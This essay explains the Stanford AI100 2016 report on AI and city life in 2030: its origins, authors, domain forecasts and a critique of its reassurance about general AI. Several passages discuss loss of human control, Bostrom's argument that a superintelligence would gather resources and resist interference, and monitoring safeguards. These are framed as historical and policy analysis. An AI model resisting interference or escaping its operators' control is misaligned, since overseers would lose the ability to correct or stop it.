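# The Stanford One Hundred Year Study's 2016 Report on AI and Life in 2030

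## How the One Hundred Year Study began and who wrote its first report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a programme at Stanford University that brings experts together about every five years to report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. A panel of seventeen authors, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, tried to work out how AI might change a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, the report was 28,000 words long and covered eight areas of life, including transport, healthcare, education and public safety. The panel also stated briefly that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat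 to humankind. Researchers who thought that risks from advanced AI deserved immediate work disagreed, and later AI100 panels took a different tone.

That dispute depends on a few terms. *General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can match skilled people across most cognitive tasks. The systems in use in 2016 were a long way from it, since engineers built each one for a particular job, such as recognising speech or recommending films. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI could put millions of people out of work without posing an existential risk, and a fairly modest system could escape its operators' control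 without being superintelligent.

One more idea links general AI to superintelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that once AI passed some threshold of ability, it would be clever enough to improve its own design. The improved version would spot further improvements, and the cascade would leave human abilities far behind. Good named this an "intelligence explosion", and, as MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* records, later writers called it the "singularity". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that set out to reduce the risk of such an event ending in catastrophe.)

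### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI100 grew out of an earlier attempt by AI researchers to assess Good's idea. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and it had 25 members, including the chairs. AAAI asked the panel to review and answer concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", citing Good and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity.

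The members split into three groups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress and on control, Milind Tambe the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After some months of email and telephone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose it partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. They thought the two situations differed, though, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers in 2009 spoke openly of somewhat disappointing progress in their field.

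Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report published that August, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these possibilities wanted researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to nearer problems. The panel still agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify its possible forms, so that people could estimate how likely each was.

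Those two recommendations fit together awkwardly, because it was early to reassure the public that the event was unlikely if researchers still had to define it before they could judge its likelihood. The chairs mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not lay it out in the interim report, which has no estimates and no argument for why self-improvement would stall. The report is therefore weak evidence that the scientists were right, though it is good evidence of what a group of leading AI researchers believed in 2009.

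In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a talk given in December 2016, Horvitz (2016) summed up the panel's longer-term findings as "differences" over the rise of superintelligence and a need to study how to specify and control what systems do. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides written some five years after the panel, Selman recalled that members had seen no great urgency, and that warnings had come from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of progress in machine perception. After fifty years of trying, researchers had systems that could begin to see and hear, thanks largely to a revival of neural networks that few of them had predicted. Researchers still had no consensus on how to respond. Selman himself favoured building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable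 limits on behaviour or a separate module to monitor a running system.

### Horvitz's framing memo

The AAAI panel had raised more questions than a single study could settle, and Horvitz concluded that the work needed to be permanent. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, whose president, John Hennessy, was a fellow computer scientist he knew. The university accepted the proposal that June and announced the project in December.

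In AI100's founding document, the framing memo *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) set out his reasons for the study and a sample of eighteen topics. They include technical trends, the main opportunities for AI, the slow spread of useful systems, privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare, crime, collaboration between people and machines, human cognition, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Four topics relate to control: the safety of autonomous systems, the loss of control of AI systems, the psychology of people and smart machines, and communication with the public.

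Under "Loss of control of AI systems," Horvitz noted that people had voiced this fear for over a hundred years. In the modern version he described, superintelligences that do not act in accordance with human wishes come to threaten humanity, either through slow and insidious refinement or through a fast jump. He asked whether such outcomes are possible, how they might arise, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help in understanding a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He thought these questions were worth studying because researchers might either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or find policies that made them less likely, and he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted."

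In the same memo, he predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work, which he blamed for needless deaths in medicine, would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also treated fear of AI as a subject for study in two of the four entries. Under psychology, he asked where fears of superintelligence come from and how popular media contribute to them. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about losing control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or stop research that would benefit humankind.

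Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, told supporters in a newsletter that two of the eighteen areas amounted to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the superintelligence control problem, the question of how people could keep a superintelligence acting as they want. MIRI itself worked on this problem. Muehlhauser added that there was no word yet on how soon anyone funded by the programme would work on it.

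In the memo, AI100's founder asked directly whether a catastrophic loss of control was possible and how it might happen. The programme's first panel answered briefly two years later.

There were signs of a narrower focus before that panel began. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard who chaired AI100's governing committee, presented the project at a large AI conference in the summer of 2015. Her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz, 2015), listed all eighteen topics and then gave separate slides to opportunities, slow adoption, ethics, human–computer teamwork, the safety of autonomous systems, and communication. Loss of control had no slide of its own and came up under communication, as an anxiety that might hold back beneficial uses of AI. Slides are an incomplete record of a talk, and she did ask one breakout group to think of a costly or catastrophic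 outcome of deployed AI and how the field could make it less likely, but the narrower focus is still fairly clear.

### How AI100 works

Horvitz and his wife Mary fund the programme through an endowment they created at Stanford in 2014. Horvitz has described the study as endowed for as long as the university exists, and that longevity was the reason for choosing a university. Schaffhauser (2015), in *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years*, quoted Russ Altman, the Stanford professor of bioengineering who became AI100's faculty director, as saying that nobody could be sure what "artificial intelligence" would mean in 30 or 70 years, but that it was a pretty good bet Stanford would still be around.

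A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the programme. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel of experts, who spend about a year on one report, and gives the panel a *charge*, the written task for that report. The panel writes the report, the committee publicises it, and Stanford keeps an open archive of reports and deliberations. In Horvitz's timeline, committees and panels alternate in this way until 2115.

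The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) named seven members of the first Standing Committee. Besides Grosz, Altman and Horvitz, there were three more computer scientists, Yoav Shoham of Stanford, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Alan Mackworth of British Columbia, and one lawyer, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. The committee finished its *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015) in August 2015. The abstract set the horizon at 2030 and the subject as daily life, which the committee had narrowed to North American cities.

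The Standing Committee framed the question and the panel answered it, but their roles were not completely separate. Horvitz, the donor, sat on the committee, which chose the subject and recruited the authors. The committee evidently had views on the text too, since the panel's acknowledgements thank Grosz for mediating "between two large, very passionate committees". The committee as well as the panel may therefore help explain why the first report gave so little room to Horvitz's question about control. Horvitz was present when the committee settled the charge, and his memo had raised many other questions.

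*A Century-Long Study of the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (2014), a news report on the launch, gave late 2015 as the expected date of the first report, which came out about nine months after that. A second panel reported in 2021, and the third report is for 2026. AI100 is now based at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2009 AAAI panel, chairs the Standing Committee.

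### The public argument of 2014–16

While AI100 was getting started, the argument about superintelligence reached a mass audience. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom, of Oxford, argued that a machine far more capable than people need not share their aims, that almost any aim would give it reason to gather resources and resist interference, and that people would therefore have to solve the control problem before anyone built such a machine. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned the same year that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, suggested that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many AI researchers, including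 Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The letter was much milder than the warnings, and its research agenda covered law and labour economics as well as the control of advanced systems. Journalists soon connected Stanford's project with this debate. Anderson's *Stanford Launches 100 Year Study of AI* presented it against the background of Hawking's and Musk's warnings. Sebastian Thrun, the roboticist who led Google's self-driving car project and a member of the 2009 panel, marked the launch by telling a reporter, "My take is that A.I. is taking over." Stone thought the public had learned most of what it knew about AI from science fiction, and he offered his panel's report as a realistic alternative.

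### The seventeen members

The Standing Committee recruited Stone first. He works on machine learning, robotics and multiagent systems, in which several programs or robots cooperate or compete. He later led the Standing Committee, according to Revista IDEES's *Peter Stone*.

Thirteen of the seventeen panel members worked at universities. Ten were in the United States: Stone and William Press at the University of Texas at Austin, Erik Brynjolfsson and Julie Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ryan Calo at the University of Washington, Greg Hager at Johns Hopkins, Julia Hirschberg at Columbia, David Parkes at Harvard, AnnaLee Saxenian at Berkeley and Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California. Three were abroad: Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, Sarit Kraus at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University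 of British Columbia. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle.

Most of the panel members were AI researchers, with expertise in robotics, language, machine learning and the study of interacting agents. A minority came from other fields, including the economist Brynjolfsson, the law professor Calo, and Saxenian, who studies regional economies. The recruiters had wanted a broader mix of disciplines and countries than they could recruit in the time they had.

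None of the seventeen members came from an organisation that worked mainly on long-term risks from AI, such as MIRI, the Future of Life Institute or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. AI100 described them as experts in AI and "AI-savvy scholars" of law, political science, policy and economics, and did not describe any of them as an expert in long-term safety. Some may still have worked on the problem.

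At least five members of the Study Panel had already discussed loss of control of AI at length. Stone, Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which examined the subject and was mostly sceptical. Grosz, Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell of the Standing Committee had sat on it too, so nine of the 24 people on the two bodies had taken part. Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz and had since reported a change of mood among his colleagues, was on neither body.

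## Why the report studied a North American city in 2030

The Standing Committee chose both the place and the date quickly. When AI100 launched in December 2014, the committee expected to have several years to shape the programme, find a subject and recruit authors. Within a few months, AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention too quickly for that plan, so the committee shortened the schedule, and the full panel started work in the autumn of 2015. The short schedule explains some of the limits on what the panel covered.

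### The charge and the reasons behind it

In the charge, Grosz and colleagues asked the panel to identify advances that AI might make over the next fifteen years and how these could affect daily life. To help improve the outcome, they also wanted the panel to discuss how engineers should design the new systems and what policies should apply to them. They listed ten parts of life that AI would probably change by 2030, including work, transport, personal relationships and self-image. They warned that surprises were also likely, both from unanticipated abilities and from disruptive effects of expected advances.

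AI100's committee also considered asking for a survey of the state of AI's subfields, or for a close study of a single technology, such as machine learning or natural language processing. Another option was to study one area of application, such as healthcare. In the preface to the 2016 report, the committee explained that it preferred a broad theme because the uses of AI would not arrive separately from one another or from other changes in technology and society. Grosz gave the same reason in The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016), saying the committee wanted to place the topics in the world "because that's where you really see the impact happening."

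The committee chose a city because cities have been central to most of human experience and most people live in large urban areas. In his slides on the committee's charge, Horvitz added that multiple AI services depend on one another. This is the better argument because it is a reason to study a place rather than a list of technologies. For example, one resident might ride in a driverless car to a hospital that uses diagnostic software, and pass police cameras on the way.

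The panel only partly followed this through. It gave each area of life its own section and wrote none that covered the city as a whole. Some connections do come up, though. Driverless cars reappear in the pages on elderly people, who could use them to stay independent, and in those on taxation, where the panel pointed out that many cities rely on income from speeding and parking tickets. Cities would lose some of that income if cars obeyed the law and parked themselves somewhere distant, an effect that a study of transport alone could easily have missed.

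The report focused on North America mostly for practical reasons. Cities and cultures vary greatly around the world, and a first panel with about a year to work could not cover them all adequately. This choice is slightly at odds with the argument for studying cities, because most city dwellers live outside North America. The committee said it expected the findings to have "broader global relevance" and planned to widen later studies, but it did not say which findings would apply to cities such as Lagos or Jakarta.

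The committee gave no explicit reason in the preface for choosing 2030. The panel looked fifteen years back and fifteen years ahead. Grosz told The Daily Texan that nobody could predict even 50 years ahead, let alone a hundred, which is a reason to avoid a distant date but not to choose 2030 in particular. Because the programme reports every five years, a fairly near date lets later panels check the forecasts while people still remember them. The committee seems to have had this in mind, since it hoped the report would be useful for both its failures and its successes at prediction.

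Neither body said much about what made a city "typical". The panel did not specify its city's population, layout or income level, and took its examples from New York, Los Angeles, Cincinnati and elsewhere. In practice, it described the United States. Across the eight areas it studied, Canada comes up mainly because Ontario had passed rules for testing driverless cars, and Mexico is not mentioned.

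### The eight domains

The panel chose its own topics within the charge, using online brainstorming sessions to find the sectors where AI seemed most likely to affect city life before 2030. Its members drafted several sections in a full day at an AI conference in February 2016, revised them over the following months, and met again in July to agree on the main messages. They were writing for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers, so they produced a two-page summary, a longer overview and the full text.

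The panel chose eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities (poor neighbourhoods and groups such as homeless young people), public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. Stanford News described five of these as areas of application and three as studies of AI's effects, such as its effect on jobs. The domains only loosely match the committee's charge, which listed ten parts of life. Education and entertainment were not on that list, and the environment was listed but received no section.

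For each domain, the panel set out to describe what had changed since about 2000 and project what would change by 2030. The table summarizes seven of the domains, and transportation follows in more detail.

| Domain | Since about 2000 | Expected by 2030 | Difficulties the panel stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and service robots | Robot vacuum cleaners, with sixteen million Roombas in use, and few other successes | Special-purpose robots that deliver packages, clean offices and improve security; better robot arms in homes, perhaps around 2025 | Reliable hardware at a price people will pay |
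| Healthcare | Surgical robots in nearly 750,000 procedures a year; electronic patient records, badly implemented | Software that helps doctors with diagnosis and gives scans a first or second check, but no fully automated radiology | Trust among doctors and patients, privacy law, slow approval of software |
| Education | Tutoring programs; online courses with tens of thousands of students | Wider use of tutoring programs and virtual reality alongside human teachers | Lack of money, and lack of evidence that the tools help students learn |
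| Low-resource communities | Early projects, such as predicting which children are at risk of lead poisoning | No dated forecast; more such projects if funders support them | Little funding for research without commercial value; trust |
| Public safety and security | Fraud detection, surveillance cameras, software that predicts where crime will happen | Heavy reliance on these tools in the typical city | Bias, privacy and civil liberties |
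| Employment and the workplace | Stagnant median incomes; digital technology affecting mid-skilled workers most | AI takes over tasks more often than whole jobs, and creates some new jobs | Fear of being pushed aside; how to share the gains |
| Entertainment | Social networks, recommendation software, video and music made by users | More interactive and personalised entertainment; easier tools for making films and music | Less contact between people; media companies with control over what individuals see |

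The panel had more history to work with in some domains than in others. It could trace robot vacuum cleaners model by model, but it could describe only a few promising projects for low-resource communities, because AI researchers had paid them so little attention. It said that even AI's current effects on employment were hard to assess, because a recession, globalisation and ordinary digital technology had changed the labour market over the same years. Its employment forecasts therefore deserve less confidence than its forecasts about home robots, which could draw on sales figures.

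Most of the forecasts are also hard to score, because the panel usually wrote that things were likely or would expand significantly without giving a number. Its negative forecasts are more specific. For example, it did not expect fully automated radiology within fifteen years, and it thought computers were unlikely to fully replace human teaching in schools.

The panel also gave little weight to positions that its members considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, though these were common in the press. They wanted a sober assessment from people who worked on the technology. This probably protected the report from hype, but it also means that the forecasts represent the middle of one group's opinion. They don't show how far the members disagreed, or how likely they thought an extreme outcome was.

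### Transportation as an example

Stone had worked on driverless cars since 2003, and he told reporters that transportation was the domain that excited him most. The panel started with the gradual automation of ordinary cars. Satellite navigation reached private cars in 2001, and manufacturers then added assisted parking in 2003, lane-departure systems in 2004, cruise control that adapts to traffic in 2005, blind-spot monitoring in 2007 and automatic lane changes in 2015. Meanwhile, smartphones supplied enough location data to make live traffic prediction and ride-hailing services like Uber possible.

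Self-driving cars progressed less evenly. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a contest for driverless vehicles in the desert, and no team finished. By 2016 Google's test cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had sent its customers a software update that let their existing cars do some of the driving. The panel attributed this progress to better sensors and to machine learning for perception. It noted that the necessary components had existed in 2000, but few people then predicted that mainstream companies would be developing and deploying such cars by 2015.

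The report then forecast that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". Sensing software would soon outperform people at the kinds of perception driving requires, and improvements in planning would follow. The section gave one adoption date before 2030, a prediction from a *Business Insider* article that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020, which the panel repeated without comment. The panel expected that people in the typical city of 2030 would own fewer cars and live further from work. The average American commuter, who spent 25 minutes driving each way, could work or relax instead. Cities might need less parking, and people who were young, old or disabled would find it easier to get around. The panel also expected self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles, but it doubted that flying quadcopters, or vehicles that looked very different from those of 2016, would be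 in wide use by 2030.

The panel made a firmer forecast about self-driving cars in its overview than its detailed analysis supported. In the overview, it wrote that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. In the transportation section, it wrote that the effect on total car use was hard to predict and that mileage could rise, because empty cars would also make trips and people might travel more if they did not have to drive. It also wrote there that the wider social changes depended on rapid adoption and on cars that drove better than people.

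The obstacles it named were varied:

- **Hardware.** Manufacturers first had to make the physical equipment safe and robust enough.
- **Attention.** In a partly automated car, the driver has to take over when something goes wrong. The panel worried that drivers would pay less attention as they came to trust the car, and so be least reliable when the car most needed them. The first death involving such a car, a Tesla, had occurred a few months before the report came out.
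- **Acceptance.** Nobody knew how much better than human drivers the cars would have to be before the public accepted them, and the panel expected their accidents to attract more attention than ordinary ones.
- **Security and privacy.** Connected cars would give hackers new targets and would collect data about people's movements.
- **Ethics.** Programmers might have to decide in advance whom a car should put at risk when a crash is unavoidable. Stone's example was a choice between the driver and pedestrians.
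- **Law.** Four American states, Ontario, the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland had rules for testing driverless cars on public roads, and none of these settled who was to blame for an accident.
- **City infrastructure.** Cities had been slower than carmakers to adopt sensors and optimisation, because of cost, differing priorities, the difficulty of coordinating so many parties, and public concern about privacy.

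Driverless taxis and trucks now share the road with human drivers in some cities and on some highways but have not replaced them, according to the panel chair's early 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence: Looking Forward 15 Years*, in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Stone (2025) wrote that timelines for transportation kept slipping and that much of what the panel had projected for 2030 now seemed reasonable for 2040.

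That is a delay of about ten years on a fifteen-year forecast, in the domain where the panel had the most data and its chair had the most experience. The panel knew of many obstacles but still misjudged how long they would delay the technology, so it seems much easier to identify what stands in a technology's way than to predict when it will arrive.

### What the scope left out

The committee and the panel stated some exclusions and left others implicit. They explicitly excluded other regions, for the reasons given above, and military uses. The committee wrote that military uses fell outside the scope because of the focus on North American cities, and added that it did not mean to play down the need to monitor AI in warfare, including "potentially destabilizing developments and deployments."

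The focus on a city does little to explain why the panel left out weapons and the conduct of war, though it was reasonable to leave those subjects to specialists. Horvitz had listed warfare among the eighteen topics in his framing memo, and a city's residents have an obvious interest in whether AI makes war more likely. The panel also found it hard to keep the military out of the report. It traced driverless cars back to DARPA's contest, and its education section describes a program that teaches Air Force technicians to find electrical faults and another that prepares soldiers for dealing with people from other cultures.

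The panel made no such statement about industries outside the city. Its summary has one sentence on AI and robots in farming, food processing, warehouses and factories, where employers struggle to attract younger workers, but the report does not give these industries a domain of their own. On law, the panel said that a comprehensive examination was beyond the scope of a first report, and that its list of legal issues dealt largely with US domestic policy. It still called its policy recommendations "broadly applicable to other places over time". That may be true of its advice that governments should acquire expertise in AI, but it is harder to accept for its recommendations about particular American statutes on computer fraud and copyright.

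The report considers the years up to 2030, but the panel looked well past that date when it discussed employment. It wrote that a large share of the workforce might lose well-paid "cognitive" jobs in the long run, and that most citizens' labour might be worth too little to support an acceptable standard of living. It raised the idea of a guaranteed basic income, and suggested that artificially intelligent "children" might one day support their human "parents".

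After publication, several readers pointed out that the panel was too narrow in geography and discipline. The committee accepted this and blamed the short schedule. It added more social scientists and humanities scholars to its own membership and made planning for later reports more inclusive. Stone defended the scope by telling The Daily Texan that AI100 was a series and that later studies, each by a different panel, might look at other regions and at military uses. This is a fair answer to most complaints about the first report, as no single panel could cover everything in a year. It is less satisfying for problems that need early work, because any subject the first panel skipped had to wait at least five years for the next.

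### What a study of this kind can support

Dividing the subject into eight domains made sense if AI progressed one application at a time, as the panel believed. It wrote that each application needed years of focused research and its own careful construction. In UT Austin's *Q&A with Peter Stone*, published the day the report was released, Stone explained that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, and that progress on one would not deliver the other, though people tend to assume that a machine able to drive should also be able to fold laundry. If he was right, the panel was sensible to forecast each domain separately, asking about its hardware, data, laws and public trust. Such forecasts can be wrong, as the one about cars was, but later panels can see where they went wrong.

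The same method cannot show whether the belief behind it is true. If one system could learn many kinds of work, technical barriers in several domains might fall at about the same time, and all eight forecasts could become outdated at once. In 2025 Stone still maintained that AI was a collection of many technologies. But he knew of little progress in low-resource communities, and he wrote that the greatest hope there was probably general-purpose technology that people could adapt with little or no special development. In 2016 the panel had found no general-purpose AI and had treated each application as a separate long project.

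Surprises also make long forecasts harder. The committee's charge warned that unexpected abilities were likely. The panel expected techniques to advance gradually, without sudden jumps, but allowed that small improvements could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". Its history of driverless cars shows how much can change in fifteen years, since a panel writing in 2000 would probably have left them out of a forecast for 2015. Forecasts for thirty or fifty years ahead are far more prone to error, and a list of the obstacles facing existing products is little help in guessing what researchers might build by then.

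The panel's domain studies therefore have little bearing on the questions about loss of control in Horvitz's memo. They cover what commuters, patients, pupils and workers could expect from specialised systems, and none examines whether people could correct or stop a machine much more capable than those of 2016. Someone could accept every forecast in the eight sections and still think that AI would become dangerous in 2045. The panel had to rely on its members' views about general AI when it reassured readers about threats to humankind.

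## What the report said about general AI and threats to humankind

The report has no separate section on general AI. It discusses the subject in about a dozen of its 28,000 words' worth of sentences, and the most quotable ones are in the summary and the overview. It never uses the word "superintelligence", and none of its 161 footnotes cites Good or Bostrom. The table lists the main passages in order.

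| Page | Part of the report | What the panel wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Summary | It had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" |
| 4 | Summary | Nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future |
| 5 | Summary | If society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI or drive it underground, and impede work on its safety |
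| 6 | Overview | There is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible" |
| 7 | Overview | No approach it had considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI existed |
| 10 | Overview | Near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", though people could use them to do harm |
| 12 | Definition of AI | AI improves in a "continual, incremental way" and does not arrive as "a bolt from the blue" |
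| 39 | Employment | It was "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a generation |
| 42 | Policy | Advances would come gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves" |
| 48 | Policy | Misunderstanding, against a background of "scare-mongering", could turn people against useful technology |

The report makes four claims that are easy to confuse: that AI is not an imminent threat, that machines with lasting goals of their own are not coming soon, that superhuman robots are probably impossible, and that public fear would do harm. A reader could accept one and reject another, and the panel supported some much better than others.

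### The imminent threat

Taken literally, the sentence about an imminent threat makes a modest claim. The panel never defined "imminent", but it then discussed the years up to 2030, so a reader can fairly take the word to cover about fifteen years. Someone who expected general AI to arrive in 2050 and go badly could have agreed with the sentence. The panel was also responding to "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", which it did not name, and it did not address the longer arguments in Bostrom's book.

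The panel wrote that it "found" no cause for concern, but it did not describe any search for one. It did not forecast when general AI might arrive or work through any scenario in which people lose control of a system. It also cited no survey of researchers, although one member, Oren Etzioni, ran his own poll that year. The panel relied on its members' knowledge of the specialised systems of 2016, which were clearly not general AI. That knowledge is good evidence about the few years after 2016, but weaker evidence about the late 2020s.

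The employment section looks further ahead, to the fear that AI would advance so fast "as to replace all human jobs" within a single generation, which from 2016 runs into the 2040s. These would include jobs that depend on judgment, so machines that could do them all would be general AI under almost any definition. The panel called this prospect highly unlikely. It noted that employment usually changes gradually and expected AI to enter the workplace slowly too. This is a sensible default, but it is based on how employers have adopted past machines, which has little bearing on how quickly researchers might build a very different kind of machine.

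### Goals and intent

The panel's one direct reason for its reassurance was that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". This assumes that a machine could threaten humankind only if it pursued goals of its own over a long period and kept itself running in the meantime. The panel did not state or defend this assumption, and it did not define the quoted terms.

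On any ordinary reading, the statement about 2016 was true. The most impressive program of the time was Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten a human champion at the board game Go that March. Its developers first trained it on games by human experts, then had it play many games against itself and improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. AlphaGo was extremely good at winning, but its developers had chosen that goal, the goal lasted only as long as a game, and the program could not maintain itself between matches.

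The panel gave no separate argument for its forecast that such machines would not come soon. It knew that researchers wanted to take reinforcement learning beyond games, and it listed the method among the most active areas of research because it might help AI act in the real world. A system that chooses long sequences of actions to get a reward is at least a step towards lasting goals. The panel did not discuss how large a step it was, or how long the remaining steps might take.

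The premise that AI must have intentions to be dangerous is also doubtful, partly because of what the panel wrote about law. The panel considered that AI might "behave in ways designers do not expect". Courts usually compensate only injuries that someone could have foreseen, so a blameless victim might bear the cost of such an accident. The panel also expected AI applications to do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and it thought courts would have to decide whom to hold responsible. It left both problems for courts to resolve case by case, and it didn't ask whether unexpected behaviour could do far more harm in a far more capable system.

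### Superhuman robots

The report's boldest claim combines a forecast that no superhuman robots are on the horizon with a judgment that they are probably not possible at all. It appears once, near the start of the overview, and the panel left it out of the summary.

The limits of home robots gave the panel evidence for the forecast and showed that such machines were not about to take over the world. Robots had been in homes for fifteen years, but early hopes that people would find many uses for them had come to little. Real homes have stairs and single steps, which robot vacuum cleaners can't manage, and researchers had done very little work on how robots could move around inside homes. Reliable mechanical parts were also expensive.

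The panel cited no physical limit or theoretical result to support its claim of impossibility, and the claim is hard to reconcile with its own account of intelligence. Following the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, the panel defined intelligence as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and it placed calculators, thermostats, animals and people on one spectrum with many dimensions. It wrote that the difference between a calculator and a human brain is "not one of kind, but of scale, speed ...". It noted that this view gives the human brain no special status and that many systems already exceed people, at least in speed, though human intelligence was still unmatched in versatility. But if the difference is one of degree, it is hard to see why machines would probably never close the gap.

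The sentence can also be read more narrowly. It begins "Unlike in the movies", so the panel may have used "race of superhuman robots" to mean what films show, a population of walking machines with a common purpose. Read that way, the sentence is much easier to defend, but it has almost nothing to do with superintelligence, which needs no body, and does not answer Hawking's or Bostrom's worries.

Horvitz had asked in his memo whether a catastrophic loss of control was possible, and he had hoped that researchers might show that it was not. The report's answer, "probably" not, is an opinion because it comes without an argument. It deserves some weight because seventeen well-informed people put their names to it, but it would deserve more if they had given their reasons.

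### Fear and suspicion

The panel wrote in one sentence, without hedging, that missteps "will result" if society approaches AI primarily with fear. It explained very little of how this would happen, but there is a plausible mechanism. Frightened voters might push legislators into crude rules, and careful companies might then stop work or move abroad. The developers who carried on would have less reason to be open about their work, and safety research would suffer because it requires access to real systems.

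In the framing memo, Horvitz had proposed studying whether anxiety might slow useful research. The panel predicted that it would, without doing the study. Its nearest evidence is a comparison of privacy regulation in four European countries and the United States, from a book by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, the lawyer on the Standing Committee. In countries with strict and detailed rules, such as Spain and France, companies concentrated on avoiding fines, which discouraged both innovation and strong privacy protection. In the United States and Germany, where regulators combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, companies hired professional staff and took more responsibility for privacy. The comparison is useful evidence about how to write rules, but it provides little evidence about the effects of fear, since the panel did not suggest that fear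 led to the Spanish and French approach.

The field had also lost public support once before, in the mid-1980s, when interest in AI fell and funding dried up. Nilsson called this period the "AI winter". The panel blamed the shortcomings of the research, which had produced no significant practical successes. Because the decline came from disappointment, it is better evidence that hype can harm the field than that fear can.

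The panel also left out how worry can help. Passengers' fear of crashes, for example, has hardly held back research into aviation safety. Needless alarm and too little alarm both do harm, and comparing those harms requires judging how likely the danger is. The panel's warning about fear therefore depends on its other claims about general AI.

### The best case for the panel

In 2016 the panel had good reasons to doubt that general AI was near, and it could have made more of them.

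AI systems were narrow even when they beat people. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, largely because it organised and retrieved information efficiently. AlphaGo beat a top Go player in 2016. None of the three programs could play either of the other games. Software was similarly limited in medicine. It could often recognise what was in a picture, but a radiologist has to make a much finer judgement, such as whether a slightly darker smudge in a liver might be cancer.

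Researchers also worked in separate subfields, such as vision, language, planning and robotics. The panel thought this had brought deep technical progress, but that building intelligence "at any reasonable scale" would require integrating many different ideas. It expected researchers to run into "inevitable limitations" of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and to bring back some of the field's older methods. Its short history of AI cited a 1990 paper by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist on the panel, for the idea that engineers must build intelligent systems from the ground up, with each system solving its real task at every stage. If all this was right, general AI could not arrive unnoticed, because researchers would first have to integrate these ideas.

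The same pages, however, describe one method already spreading across AI's subfields. Deep learning had transformed computer vision within a few years and was making inroads into speech and language. The panel reported this as good news for each subfield and did not ask what would happen if the spread continued.

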